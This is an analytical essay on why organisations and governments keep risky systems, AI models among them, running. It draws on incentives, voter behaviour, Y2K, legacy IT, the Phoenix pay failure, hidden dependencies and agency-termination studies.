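In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the "capability" of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour produces. Maintenance and training build capability slowly, and it declines without them. A manager who is missing a target can move hours from maintenance to production. Output rises at once because the machines are still in good order, but breakdowns come later, leaving the manager with a larger gap to close and less time for maintenance. Repenning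 and Sterman call this the capability trap. When someone adds maintenance instead, output falls before it improves.

Promotions then reinforce the trap. A company with frequent crises comes to depend on people who can rescue a late project or restart a production line, and it promotes them, while staff who prevented a crisis have no rescue to show. The rescuers become the senior managers and tend to favour people like themselves.

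A 1991 study compared the chemicals company Du Pont with the leading firms in its industry. For plants of equal value, Du Pont's maintenance bill was 10–30% higher, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team built a simulation game in which staff ran an imaginary plant and saw, within hours, what years of skipped maintenance would do. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%. Costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not adopt it, although better-run plants may have been more likely to do so.

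BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers kept going because the game had prepared them for the increase. Pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, using a fix that members had known about for eight years. The fix took two weeks and $5,000 to make, and saved $1.5 million a year.

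These cases support the incentive view less clearly than the title suggests. Du Pont and BP changed people's behaviour mainly by changing their beliefs, without a new system of pay or promotion. Repenning and Sterman also describe misjudgement. In one of their examples, managers demand six more productive hours a week from each worker. The managers get two from extra effort and four from skipped training and maintenance, and conclude that pressure worked three times as well as it did.

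Pumps also fail often enough for a drop in failures to be measured. Lima had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998, so anyone who doubted the programme could check the figures. An insurer whose model has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year will never have figures like these, and the person who removes the model has even less evidence of having prevented a failure than a maintenance engineer does.

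### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether voters give politicians credit for prevention. It combines US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. Healy and Malhotra examined whether the president's party did better in a county when it received more federal money, after allowing for the damage there, the party's previous result and nationwide swings. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences.

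| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | About 0.8 percentage points more when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | None detectable |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detectable | About $7 less damage per dollar within one election cycle |

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of damage over all future years. A president who wanted only to be re-elected would still spend the money on disaster relief, where about $27,000 won one extra vote.

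Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded collective purposes such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore simply prefer cheques to public works, whether the money comes before or after a disaster. The data are insufficient to tell, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Under either explanation, withdrawing a risky AI system would go unrewarded, because no individual receives money when an accident is prevented.

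Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even at the expense of other things, preferred it to relief, and rewarded candidates more for it than for relief. Respondents give up nothing by saying they favor prevention, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass as often as other measures do. They suggest that voters may not reward prevention at elections because they seldom hear about it. Politicians may rarely publicize it because they misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster.

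The two sets of results are compatible, because a ballot measure asks people about prevention directly, whereas in a presidential election they have to remember who paid for a levee that held. If voters fail to reward prevention because they lack information, publicity should help, and there is a little evidence that it does. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

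### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent much of the late 1990s fixing this, which cost an estimated $100 billion in the United States alone. When the date arrived, very little went wrong. Uenuma (2019) recalls in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* that the bug soon became a punch line. A Newsday commentator complains that the public took the quiet night as a sign of a hoax rather than of successful repairs.

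People still dispute whether the money was well spent. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The economist John Quiggin had argued before 2000 that most systems could wait until something broke, an approach known as "fix on failure", and in *The Y2K scare* (2005) he concludes that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that few things went wrong even where people had done little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools made no preparations.

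The Senate committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries that started late had borrowed methods and software from those that started early, that many had done more in the last two months than anyone realised, and that some had simply set their clocks back or put extra staff on standby. Quiggin replies that if late starters could manage so cheaply, Australia should have done the same. According to the committee's figures, experts had also overestimated part of the danger. In late 1998 they expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail, but tests a year later suggested a rate of 0.001%.

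The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that organisations had to repair systems that could not be allowed to stop, such as an aircraft's navigation. His complaint in *Y2K*, written 25 years later, is about everything else, including advice to check microwave ovens. The experience of small businesses supports him on systems that someone could repair in a day. For the large payroll, tax and benefit systems in between, nobody can say how much trouble the repairs prevented, because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia's official report on a programme that cost about A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Companies had no reason to report failures they had fixed, so there is no full count of those either.

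The Y2K bug is a counterexample to this section's view, because prevention was fully funded. Quiggin explains this by incentives too. An official who argued for waiting would gain little if all went well and would be blamed if a system failed. Demanding full repairs was safer, because people could credit the repairs if New Year passed quietly. Companies in the United States also expected to lose in court if they had ignored a well-known risk.

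People had reason to fix the Year 2000 bug to avoid blame, because the fault was publicly known and had a date. Anyone who did nothing would have been easy to identify on 1 January. Organisations could also repair or replace their systems, so customers didn't lose a service. When an AI model has a fault that hasn't visibly caused harm, there is usually no deadline, outsiders may not know about the fault, and withdrawing the model takes something away from the people who use it.

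### Organised losers and scattered winners

The people who lose from a withdrawal can make trouble for whoever orders it, especially in government. For example, a programme might pay €10,000 a year to each of 5,000 farms and cost each of 10 million taxpayers €5 a year. Ending it would cost the farmers as much in total as it would save the taxpayers. But the farmers are far more likely to write to the minister, join a protest and remember the decision at the next election, because each of them would lose €10,000 while each taxpayer would save only €5.

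Eugene Bardach's *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976) was an early attempt to explain why governments so seldom try to end their policies. He argued that people fight hard to keep what they already have, that officials dislike admitting a policy was a mistake, and that politicians gain more from starting policies than from ending them.

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Even a minister who is not loss-averse will therefore act as if losses mattered more, if voters are. Weaver lists ways to avoid blame, such as keeping a question off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, and spending more money on a failing policy to delay people noticing the failure. From outside, that last tactic looks just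 like the sunk-cost fallacy, though the minister may know that the money is wasted.

Paul Pierson applied similar reasoning to welfare in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both came to power wanting to shrink welfare, but most of the large programmes outlasted them. Pierson argues that the programmes had created groups of people who depended on them and would defend them. Cuts went furthest where a government could hide them, or could divide or compensate the people affected. Thatcher's government reduced public housing by selling homes to their tenants at a discount, which gave many tenants a reason to support the policy.

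*Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board (which regulated airlines), the Interstate Commerce Commission (which regulated railways and road haulage) and its own Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which Shockley attributes to a lively network of organisations around it that produced political support when it was most in danger.

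With only four cases, other explanations are possible. An agency's useful work, for example, may both attract a strong network and keep the agency open. Three of the four agencies closed, so the comparison is better evidence of what can save a programme than it is that programmes are hard to end. It still suggests considering who would defend an AI system, as well as how many people use it.

### Who would pay for withdrawing a leading AI model

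If a developer withdraws its leading model, it starts losing income the same day. Its investors, the employees who own shares and the cloud host that rents out the computers also lose money. Deployers have to rebuild their products or find another supplier. Users notice at once and can organise, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did. The people who benefit most are those the model would have harmed, and they don't know who they are. Only rival developers can be sure of gaining, because they pick up the customers.

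In an invented example, a model earns its developer €300 million in profit a month, and its customers would lose another €200 million a month without it. New tests suggest an expected harm of €1.5 billion a month, nearly all of it to outsiders. Withdrawing the model would prevent three times as much harm as it would cost the developer and customers combined. But the developer expects to pay only a tenth of that harm, through damages and lost business, so it compares €150 million with €300 million and keeps the model. It would have a financial reason to withdraw only if it expected to pay more than a fifth.

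Competition makes withdrawal even less attractive. If half the model's use moves to a rival's model with the same fault, withdrawal prevents €750 million of harm a month instead of €1.5 billion, and some customers may never return, even after the developer fixes the fault. The developer and its rivals can each truthfully say that withdrawing alone would achieve less than it seems. If they all withdrew together, none would lose customers to the others and the full harm would stop. A regulator should arrange this, because a company has little reason to go first.

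Commercial incentives do favour removing some models. An old model takes up computers and staff that its developer could use for a new one, so developers regularly retire old models once a successor is ready. These replacements provide little evidence about whether developers would give up a leading model with nothing to put in its place. The withdrawals of Tay and Galactica are no better evidence, because both had failed in public and neither was bringing in money from paying customers.

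Deployers are in a somewhat better position to stop. A bank that drops a model from one product loses some savings but keeps its main source of income, and it has to deal with its own customers when the model makes mistakes. Even so, the manager who orders the change must explain why the bank now spends more per case than its competitors. A deployer also sees only its own incidents. The developer may see patterns across all its customers, so it often has the best evidence of a fault, but also the most to lose by acting on it.

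### When incentives favour stopping

Critics of this view reply that courts, customers and new bosses can all make it worthwhile to stop a system before it fails. The year-2000 repairs show that fear of lawsuits can make companies act before a failure on a very large scale. That fear should work best when victims know they have been harmed, a court can trace the harm to one system, and the company can afford to pay. The insurer's case fits these conditions well, because every wrongly refused customer has a refusal letter. If the insurer expected to pay for all the harm, withdrawing the model would be cheaper than keeping it.

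Liability is weaker when the harm is spread thinly, as with disinformation, or when it exceeds what the company is worth. A developer with assets of €50 billion that causes €500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. When nothing has visibly gone wrong, a bad test result in the files is still evidence that the company knew about the risk. Liability therefore gives the company a strong reason to act on the risk, but also a reason not to run the test or write the result down. Quiggin warns that fear of blame leads some organisations to make their decisions obscure so that they can deny responsibility later.

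Reputation matters most to companies whose customers buy reliability, such as suppliers to hospitals and banks. An accident could cost them years of sales, so an early warning may be enough to make them withdraw a model. But a company that does so has to explain why, and may reveal a fault that nobody outside had noticed. Rivals that say nothing then look safer. This disadvantage should shrink if an independent body tests every leading model and publishes the results, because the rivals' faults would be public too.

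A disaster elsewhere can also make prevention popular, at least for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% of voters supported it, although most of the work would be done elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra report that interest soon faded in New Orleans. Late in 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In a mid-2008 survey, only 2% named flood protection as their single top concern. A developer or regulator that wants to act on a system that has not visibly failed may therefore find it easiest in the months after an accident elsewhere.

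New leaders can stop a system without admitting a mistake of their own. Bardach listed a change of administration among the conditions that make a policy easier to end, and Staw's experiment with business students suggests the same. The advantage probably lasts only a few months, until the system's results count as the new leader's own, and it is greater for someone from outside the organisation. But new leaders avoid only the embarrassment of stopping. If a company earns most of its income from one model, a new chief executive inherits the same investors, customers and rivals, and giving up the model is almost as expensive as before.

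## The view that systems become tied into everything around them

On this view, organisations keep risky systems mainly because other people and other software have come to rely on them. Even a new chief executive with no earlier decision to defend, and with investors willing to forgive the lost income, would have to find out what else stops working when the model is switched off. Removal is expensive, its cost is hard to predict, and a botched removal can do more damage than the original fault. Managers may understand the risk and still be right to leave the system on, because the switching cost, *S*, has grown larger than the harm they expect to prevent.

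### Old systems that agencies want to leave

The best records are of government computer systems much older than today's AI. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) is a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69 in total. It scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, supplier support and security risk, and picked the 11 with the worst scores.

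Those 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Among other things, they process taxes, manage defence contracts and help to operate dams. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without modernising the system.

GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had modernised only three of them. They expected to finish another at the end of fiscal year 2035 and had no completion date for a fifth. They had done better with the 65 systems from which GAO chose the ten, finishing 28 and starting work on 34 more.

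The agencies nominated these systems as their worst, so the figures don't describe government computing in general. Most of the projects also replace systems rather than just shutting them down, because work such as tax collection has to continue. But the owners already knew these systems had problems, and many are still running them years later.

Some of the delay occurs because old systems are hard to replace. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to replace its health records system, installed a fourth product at five medical centres, and paused the rollout in April 2023 after veterans and clinicians complained. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025) gives another example, the new student aid application form, which the Department of Education launched in 2023 with errors that affected about 30% of forms. In the GAO interview *Which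 Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the official Kevin Walsh said that modernisation "isn't just a flick of the switch" and that part of him was content for the government to do without the newest technology.

Other delays seem to come more from a shortage of money or attention. The Defense Department wrote a plan in 2015 for its 60-year-old contract system but never carried it out, because the money went to other priorities. According to GAO, agencies keep obsolete systems partly because nobody requires them to decide whether to keep, replace or retire each one. GAO asked the White House budget office to require this in 2016, but the office still had not done so nine years later. GAO notes that Congress had not acted by February 2026 either. So a system's long survival is, on its own, poor evidence that removing it would cost too much.

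Agencies also told GAO that they might modernise a system because it was performing poorly, so they have less reason to act when an insecure system works well.

### A replacement that did harm

In February 2016 the Canadian government began moving its 290,000 employees from a 40-year-old pay system to a new one called Phoenix. The old system was "aging and failing", and many of the pay advisers, the specialists who ran payroll, were leaving, according to testimony and briefing notes from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2026). The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisers.

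The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how the project went wrong. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, priced the work at C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions to fit the budget, including the processing of retroactive pay. In June 2015 they found major defects and cancelled a planned pilot with one department because rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. Thirteen days before the launch, the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider the advice in time.

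Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) measured what followed.

| | Early 2016 | Spring or summer 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with an error in their pay | 30% (April) | 51% (April) |
| Open pay requests at the central pay office | 95,600 (before launch) | 494,500 (June) |
| Employees with an open request there | 35,900 (before launch) | More than 150,000 (June) |

By June 2017 the government had overpaid or underpaid its staff by more than C$520 million in total. According to infotel.ca's *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025), a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at C$5.1 billion, about 73 times the annual savings the government had expected.

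Phoenix shows that replacing a worn-out system can be far worse than keeping it longer, but the executives skipped most of the usual precautions, so it doesn't follow that replacement has to be so dangerous. Public Services and Procurement Canada blames the decision to introduce new software while moving much of the payroll staff into a single office. Better managers might have kept the same date and had a less severe failure, or learned from the pilot that the project needed another year.

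What happened after Phoenix launched supports this section's view more strongly than the launch itself. Phoenix failed in public within months, yet ten years later it still pays federal employees. Under the explanations based on psychology and incentives, a visible failure should make stopping much easier. The government couldn't stop using Phoenix because people had to be paid and it had no working system to return to. It chose to repair Phoenix, and the department says pay accuracy had reached 98.4% by the end of 2025.

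The repairs are still incomplete. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports about 233,000 overdue pay transactions in September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of a successor system, Dayforce, at more than C$4.2 billion. The first three departments are due to move to it in 2027–28. This time the government plans to run both systems until every department has switched.

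### How hidden dependencies form

Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules and exchange data with 34 personnel systems. Its builders knew about those connections and could plan for them. A hidden dependency is a person, process or system that relies on a system without that system's owner knowing, so nobody includes it in the estimate of what removing the system will cost.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described how AI models become tied into other software. "Technical debt" is the programming term for work that shortcuts create later. They warned about "undeclared consumers" of a model's predictions. For example, one team's model writes its predictions to a file or log, and another team feeds them into its own software without telling anyone. If the first team then changes or removes its model, the second team's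 software may fail, or may keep running and produce worse results that nobody notices for weeks.

The insurer's claims model could easily acquire users like these. Suppose the model gives each claim a risk score. An analyst in the fraud department copies the scores into a weekly list of customers to investigate, and the finance department uses them to predict next quarter's payments. Neither department asked for permission, so neither appears in the contract or on the model owner's list of users. A manager who consults the list of users will underestimate *S*.

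Software can also come to depend on behaviour that its supplier never promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours. If a model happens to return its answers in alphabetical order, somebody will write a program that works only with an alphabetical list. That program would stop working if the supplier changed the order, even though the change would break no promise.

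People lose track of connections when records go missing. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its database to ease the change. A model learns to use both. A year later, somebody tidying up deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, with no way of knowing that the model depends on it, and the model's predictions for older products suddenly get worse.

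Organisations also lose track of how their systems are connected when staff leave. Walsh says that many of the people who knew how to maintain the government's old systems have retired, and that some companies that made parts for them have gone out of business. An organisation may discover a forgotten connection only by breaking it, so some engineers schedule short outages to find such connections.

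Sculley and colleagues suggest requiring teams to register before they can use a model's output. This is easy to do when a model is new. Imposing the rule later means cutting off anyone who has not registered, which carries some of the same risk as switching the model off.

### Prompts and agents built around one model

Language models add a kind of dependency that Sculley and colleagues could not have studied in 2015. Deployers control these models largely through written instructions, called prompts, which their staff refine by trial and error until a particular model behaves as they want. The same prompts may work less well on another model, even a better one.

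Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and counted how often the answers would run without editing. The share fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a deployer's software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

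*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the same trouble in Tursio, a commercial search tool for businesses. Successive upgrades of the underlying GPT models made Tursio's behaviour inconsistent, and its developers had to redesign their prompts and build a set of tests to make it consistent again. They were moving between models from the same company, which should be among the easier changes.

Replacing a model takes more work if it is an agent, meaning that it carries out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a small difference early on can change everything that follows. The deployer has to recheck the whole sequence, the permissions and the points at which a human approves the work. US defence officials faced this problem on a large scale in 2026, when they had to remove Anthropic's model Claude from military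 systems.

Staffing also adjusts to automation. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, Canada's pay office received 94,000 new transactions and completed 104,000, 25,000 through automation and 79,000 by hand, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada. Without the automation, the same staff would have fallen 15,000 behind instead of reducing the backlog by 10,000. Not all of that automation is AI, but the department expects AI to take on a key role there. If it does, and the office reduces its staff to match, switching the AI off will become harder each year even if the software doesn't change.

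These examples show that changing models takes work, but not how much work a typical deployer would have to do. The amount probably varies a great deal. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could change supplier in a day, whereas a bank with hundreds of tested prompts might need months.

### When people lose the skill to take over

Removing an AI system is much easier if people can still do the work themselves. In medicine, researchers can test this ability directly, because doctors sometimes use AI with one patient and not the next.

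Several companies sell software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and draws a box around possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

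Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random to the two periods, so something other than AI could explain the fall. For instance, patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 millimetres or larger.

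| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, while AI was in use for other patients |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (same measure) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp up to 24% lower than before. The Norwegian trial therefore does not rule out a moderate loss of skill, though any loss was probably smaller than the adjusted Polish estimate of a 31% reduction.

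Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors pay less attention while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. If so, an unexpected outage would be more dangerous than a planned withdrawal that gives people time to readjust. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and all of them were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a decline in performance.

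Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". Three studies with different designs don't settle the question, but they don't support the idea that a few months with AI permanently ruins an expert's skill.

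Colonoscopy is also a favourable case, because the doctors kept doing the whole procedure themselves and the software only highlighted areas on the screen. When an organisation gives an entire task to a machine, the people who used to do it leave, and Canada's experience suggests that losing them matters more than fading skill. In the 46 departments that moved to the central pay office, the government replaced about 1,200 pay adviser posts with 460. Many of the old advisers did not move to the new office in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files each, but in July 2015 the less experienced staff in Miramichi could manage only about 150, while still using the old software.

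At 150 files each, 460 advisers could look after 69,000 files, and the office was due to receive 184,000. Even if the government had switched the old software back on after the launch, it would have had staff for little more than a third of the work. The official contingency plan did not provide for returning to the old software. The Auditor General of Canada found that in all but one of the plan's scenarios, the new system, Phoenix, was to keep running while staff dealt with the problem.

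### When dependence is a reason to keep a system

Dependence is a good reason to keep a system if removing it would do more harm than leaving it on and a milder restriction wouldn't deal with the risk. The 2016 pay system met the first condition once the old staff had gone, since a government can't leave its employees unpaid while it looks for something better. But managers often leave two things out of the comparison.

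The first omission is that dependence raises the cost of a failure as well as the cost of removal. If an insurer's billing and fraud departments both use the claims model's scores, a fault in the model can also cause wrong bills and false accusations. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that important institutions that share a model may fail at the same time. The earlier three-year comparison slightly favoured keeping the insurer's model at year five, but it assumed that a serious failure would still cost €200 million. If the extra connections had raised that cost above €225 million, withdrawal would have been the better choice.

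Managers also tend to treat the switching cost as avoidable, when often they can only postpone it. Suppliers stop supporting software, parts run out, and developers retire old models. Vendor support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036. Suppose the insurer learns in year five that the developer will retire its claims model in year eight. The insurer will have to pay the €9 million switching cost whatever it decides.

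| | Switch at year five | Wait until year eight |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | €9m | €9m |
| Savings lost over the three years | €4.5m | None |
| Expected harm over the three years | None | €12m |
| **Total** | **€13.5m** | **€21m** |

The insurer should now withdraw the model at year five, although the same figures favoured keeping it when removal looked optional. Waiting would make sense only if the switch would get at least €7.5 million cheaper, perhaps because a much better replacement was coming. The cost is more likely to rise as more connections form.

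Even when removing a system is too dangerous, dependence on it doesn't excuse an organisation from restricting it. One US agency told GAO that it had isolated an insecure system from its other computers and the internet. This allowed the system to keep working but made it much harder for attackers to reach.

If regulators or boards always accept dependence as a reason to keep a system, its owner gains by making people rely on it as quickly as possible. The nuclear executive who wanted steel and concrete in the ground before opponents noticed understood this. A fair judgment in such a case would depend on what the owner knew while the dependence was growing and what limiting it then would have required.

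The case for delaying Phoenix is fairly clear. The executives knew of serious defects before the launch. Keeping the old software and its staff for another year would have cost about C$70 million in lost savings, plus whatever was needed to maintain the ageing system. The repair bill was C$5.1 billion, so a year's delay would have been worthwhile if it had offered even a 2% chance of avoiding the failure.

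The case for limiting dependence is weaker when there is no sign of trouble. Keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, as Croy objected to Collingridge, and people often depend on a system because it is good. A hospital shouldn't ration a reliable scanner to stop its doctors from getting used to it. Limits make most sense for systems that already show signs of risk, and for the first year or two of a system that will eventually replace the people able to take over from it.

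### Telling a switching cost from a guess

When people in an organisation say "we can't switch it off", they may have studied the question carefully or they may have always assumed it. An agency cannot know what removing a system would cost until it has worked out how to remove it. GAO's review suggests that assumptions are common, since only three of the 11 worst systems had a plan that fully described what would happen to the old system. In 2024, a Treasury inspector found that the US tax service had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of the 107 old systems it had marked for retirement.

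The true cost may not be lower than people fear, because sponsors of new systems also make optimistic estimates. A US government fund for modernising computers had backed 24 projects with expected savings of about $756 million in total. GAO reported in December 2023 that they had saved $14.8 million so far, though more savings may have come later. Canada's estimate of C$4.2 billion for Dayforce omits important costs that departments will face in moving to it. An untested estimate can be too high or too low, so doubts about it should lead to a test before any removal.

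A useful estimate starts with a list of everyone who uses the system, taken from access records rather than the contract. It includes the cost of hiring and training people, and is made by those who would have to do the work. The most convincing evidence comes from a trial. The insurer could send 5% of its claims to human handlers for a month, count how many they finish, and see which departments complain about missing scores. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial was a small withdrawal of this kind. If the hospitals had believed that their doctors could no longer work without AI, the trial would have given them good reason to doubt it.

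Small trials can still miss some problems. Human handlers may cope with 5% of claims but not with all of them, and a one-month test can miss problems with a report that the finance department produces once a year. Larger trials catch more of these problems but put more customers at risk. For something like air traffic control, even a short interruption may be too dangerous, and the only safe test is to run the fallback alongside the main system and compare the results. Gartner recommended this for Phoenix, but it was possible only while the old pay system still existed.

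## The view that the difficulty is overstated

Sceptics think that the well-known examples of computer systems governments can't get rid of give a false picture. Auditors write long reports about these systems and seldom mention the ones that officials switched off without trouble. Canada's Phoenix pay system and the old US federal systems are well documented because they are still running. Sceptics argue that organisations end programmes and products all the time, that people forget the ones that have gone, and that many risky systems stay in use because keeping them is the right decision.

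Part of this argument is that keeping a system is evidence of misjudgement or bad incentives only if withdrawing it would have been better. The insurer did slightly better by keeping its claims model in the model's fifth year, even over a three-year horizon. An outsider who knew only that tests had found a fault and that the model was still running might have accused the managers of keeping it because of what they had already spent. Outsiders rarely know the expected harm, benefits and switching cost of a real system, so even a long list of risky systems still in use can't show that organisations keep too many.

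### How often governments close agencies

The sceptics' best data come from government. Many political scientists used to believe that public agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm this by comparing the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies had closed.

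Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. He compared a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973, so he would have missed an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950. Agencies that appeared only on the 1973 list had survived by definition, so they raised the total without adding any closures. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, report that he found 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had closed, and note that he admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

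Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. Using the government's official directory, he listed 426 that began between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, later corrected the list and removed agencies that the government had always meant to be temporary, which made little difference. Boin and colleagues studied bodies that President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up during the Depression, and found that an even higher share had ended.

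| Study | Agencies | Number that ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 421 that existed in 1923 or 1973 | 27 | 6% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 251 by the end of 1997 | 59% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from Lewis's list | 227 by the end of 1997 | 57% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 | 75% |

Lewis also estimated how party control affects an agency's "hazard rate", which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. When an agency created under one party's full control came under the full control of the other, the rate more than tripled.

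This fits the incentive view better than sceptics might like. A party that opposed an agency from the start has the advantages of any new leader, and may also please its own supporters by closing it. It is also acting on an old disagreement, so we can learn little from its decision about how officials respond to new evidence of risk. Few companies that use AI have anything like an opposition party waiting to take over.

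Democrats had created the Depression-era agencies, yet a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. About half of the 63 lasted no more than 12 years. The government may no longer have needed many of them once the emergency was over. It is usually easier to stop something that has finished its job than something people still use every day.

### What an agency's age and the budget reveal

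In Carpenter and Lewis's mathematical model, a politician who creates an agency doesn't know how well it will work, and learns mainly from rare failures that become public. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician waits for more evidence. The risk of closure therefore starts near zero, rises as failures accumulate at the worst agencies, and falls again once most of those agencies are gone. An older theory held instead that the risk is highest when an agency is new and falls as it gathers supporters.

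The data broadly match this pattern, although the timing is uncertain. The paper's abstract puts the peak at five years after an agency's creation, while its conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate. The two figures seem to come from different statistical models, whose estimates of the peak ranged from the second year to the twelfth.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government had a large deficit. This is surprising, since politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. But a closure costs money at first, for example in severance pay and concessions to the agency's supporters, and a government short of money may be unable to afford it. Their estimates imply that an agency living under persistently large deficits would be over 15 percentage points more likely to reach age 50. The effect weakened when they allowed for the number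 of new agencies created each year, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant.

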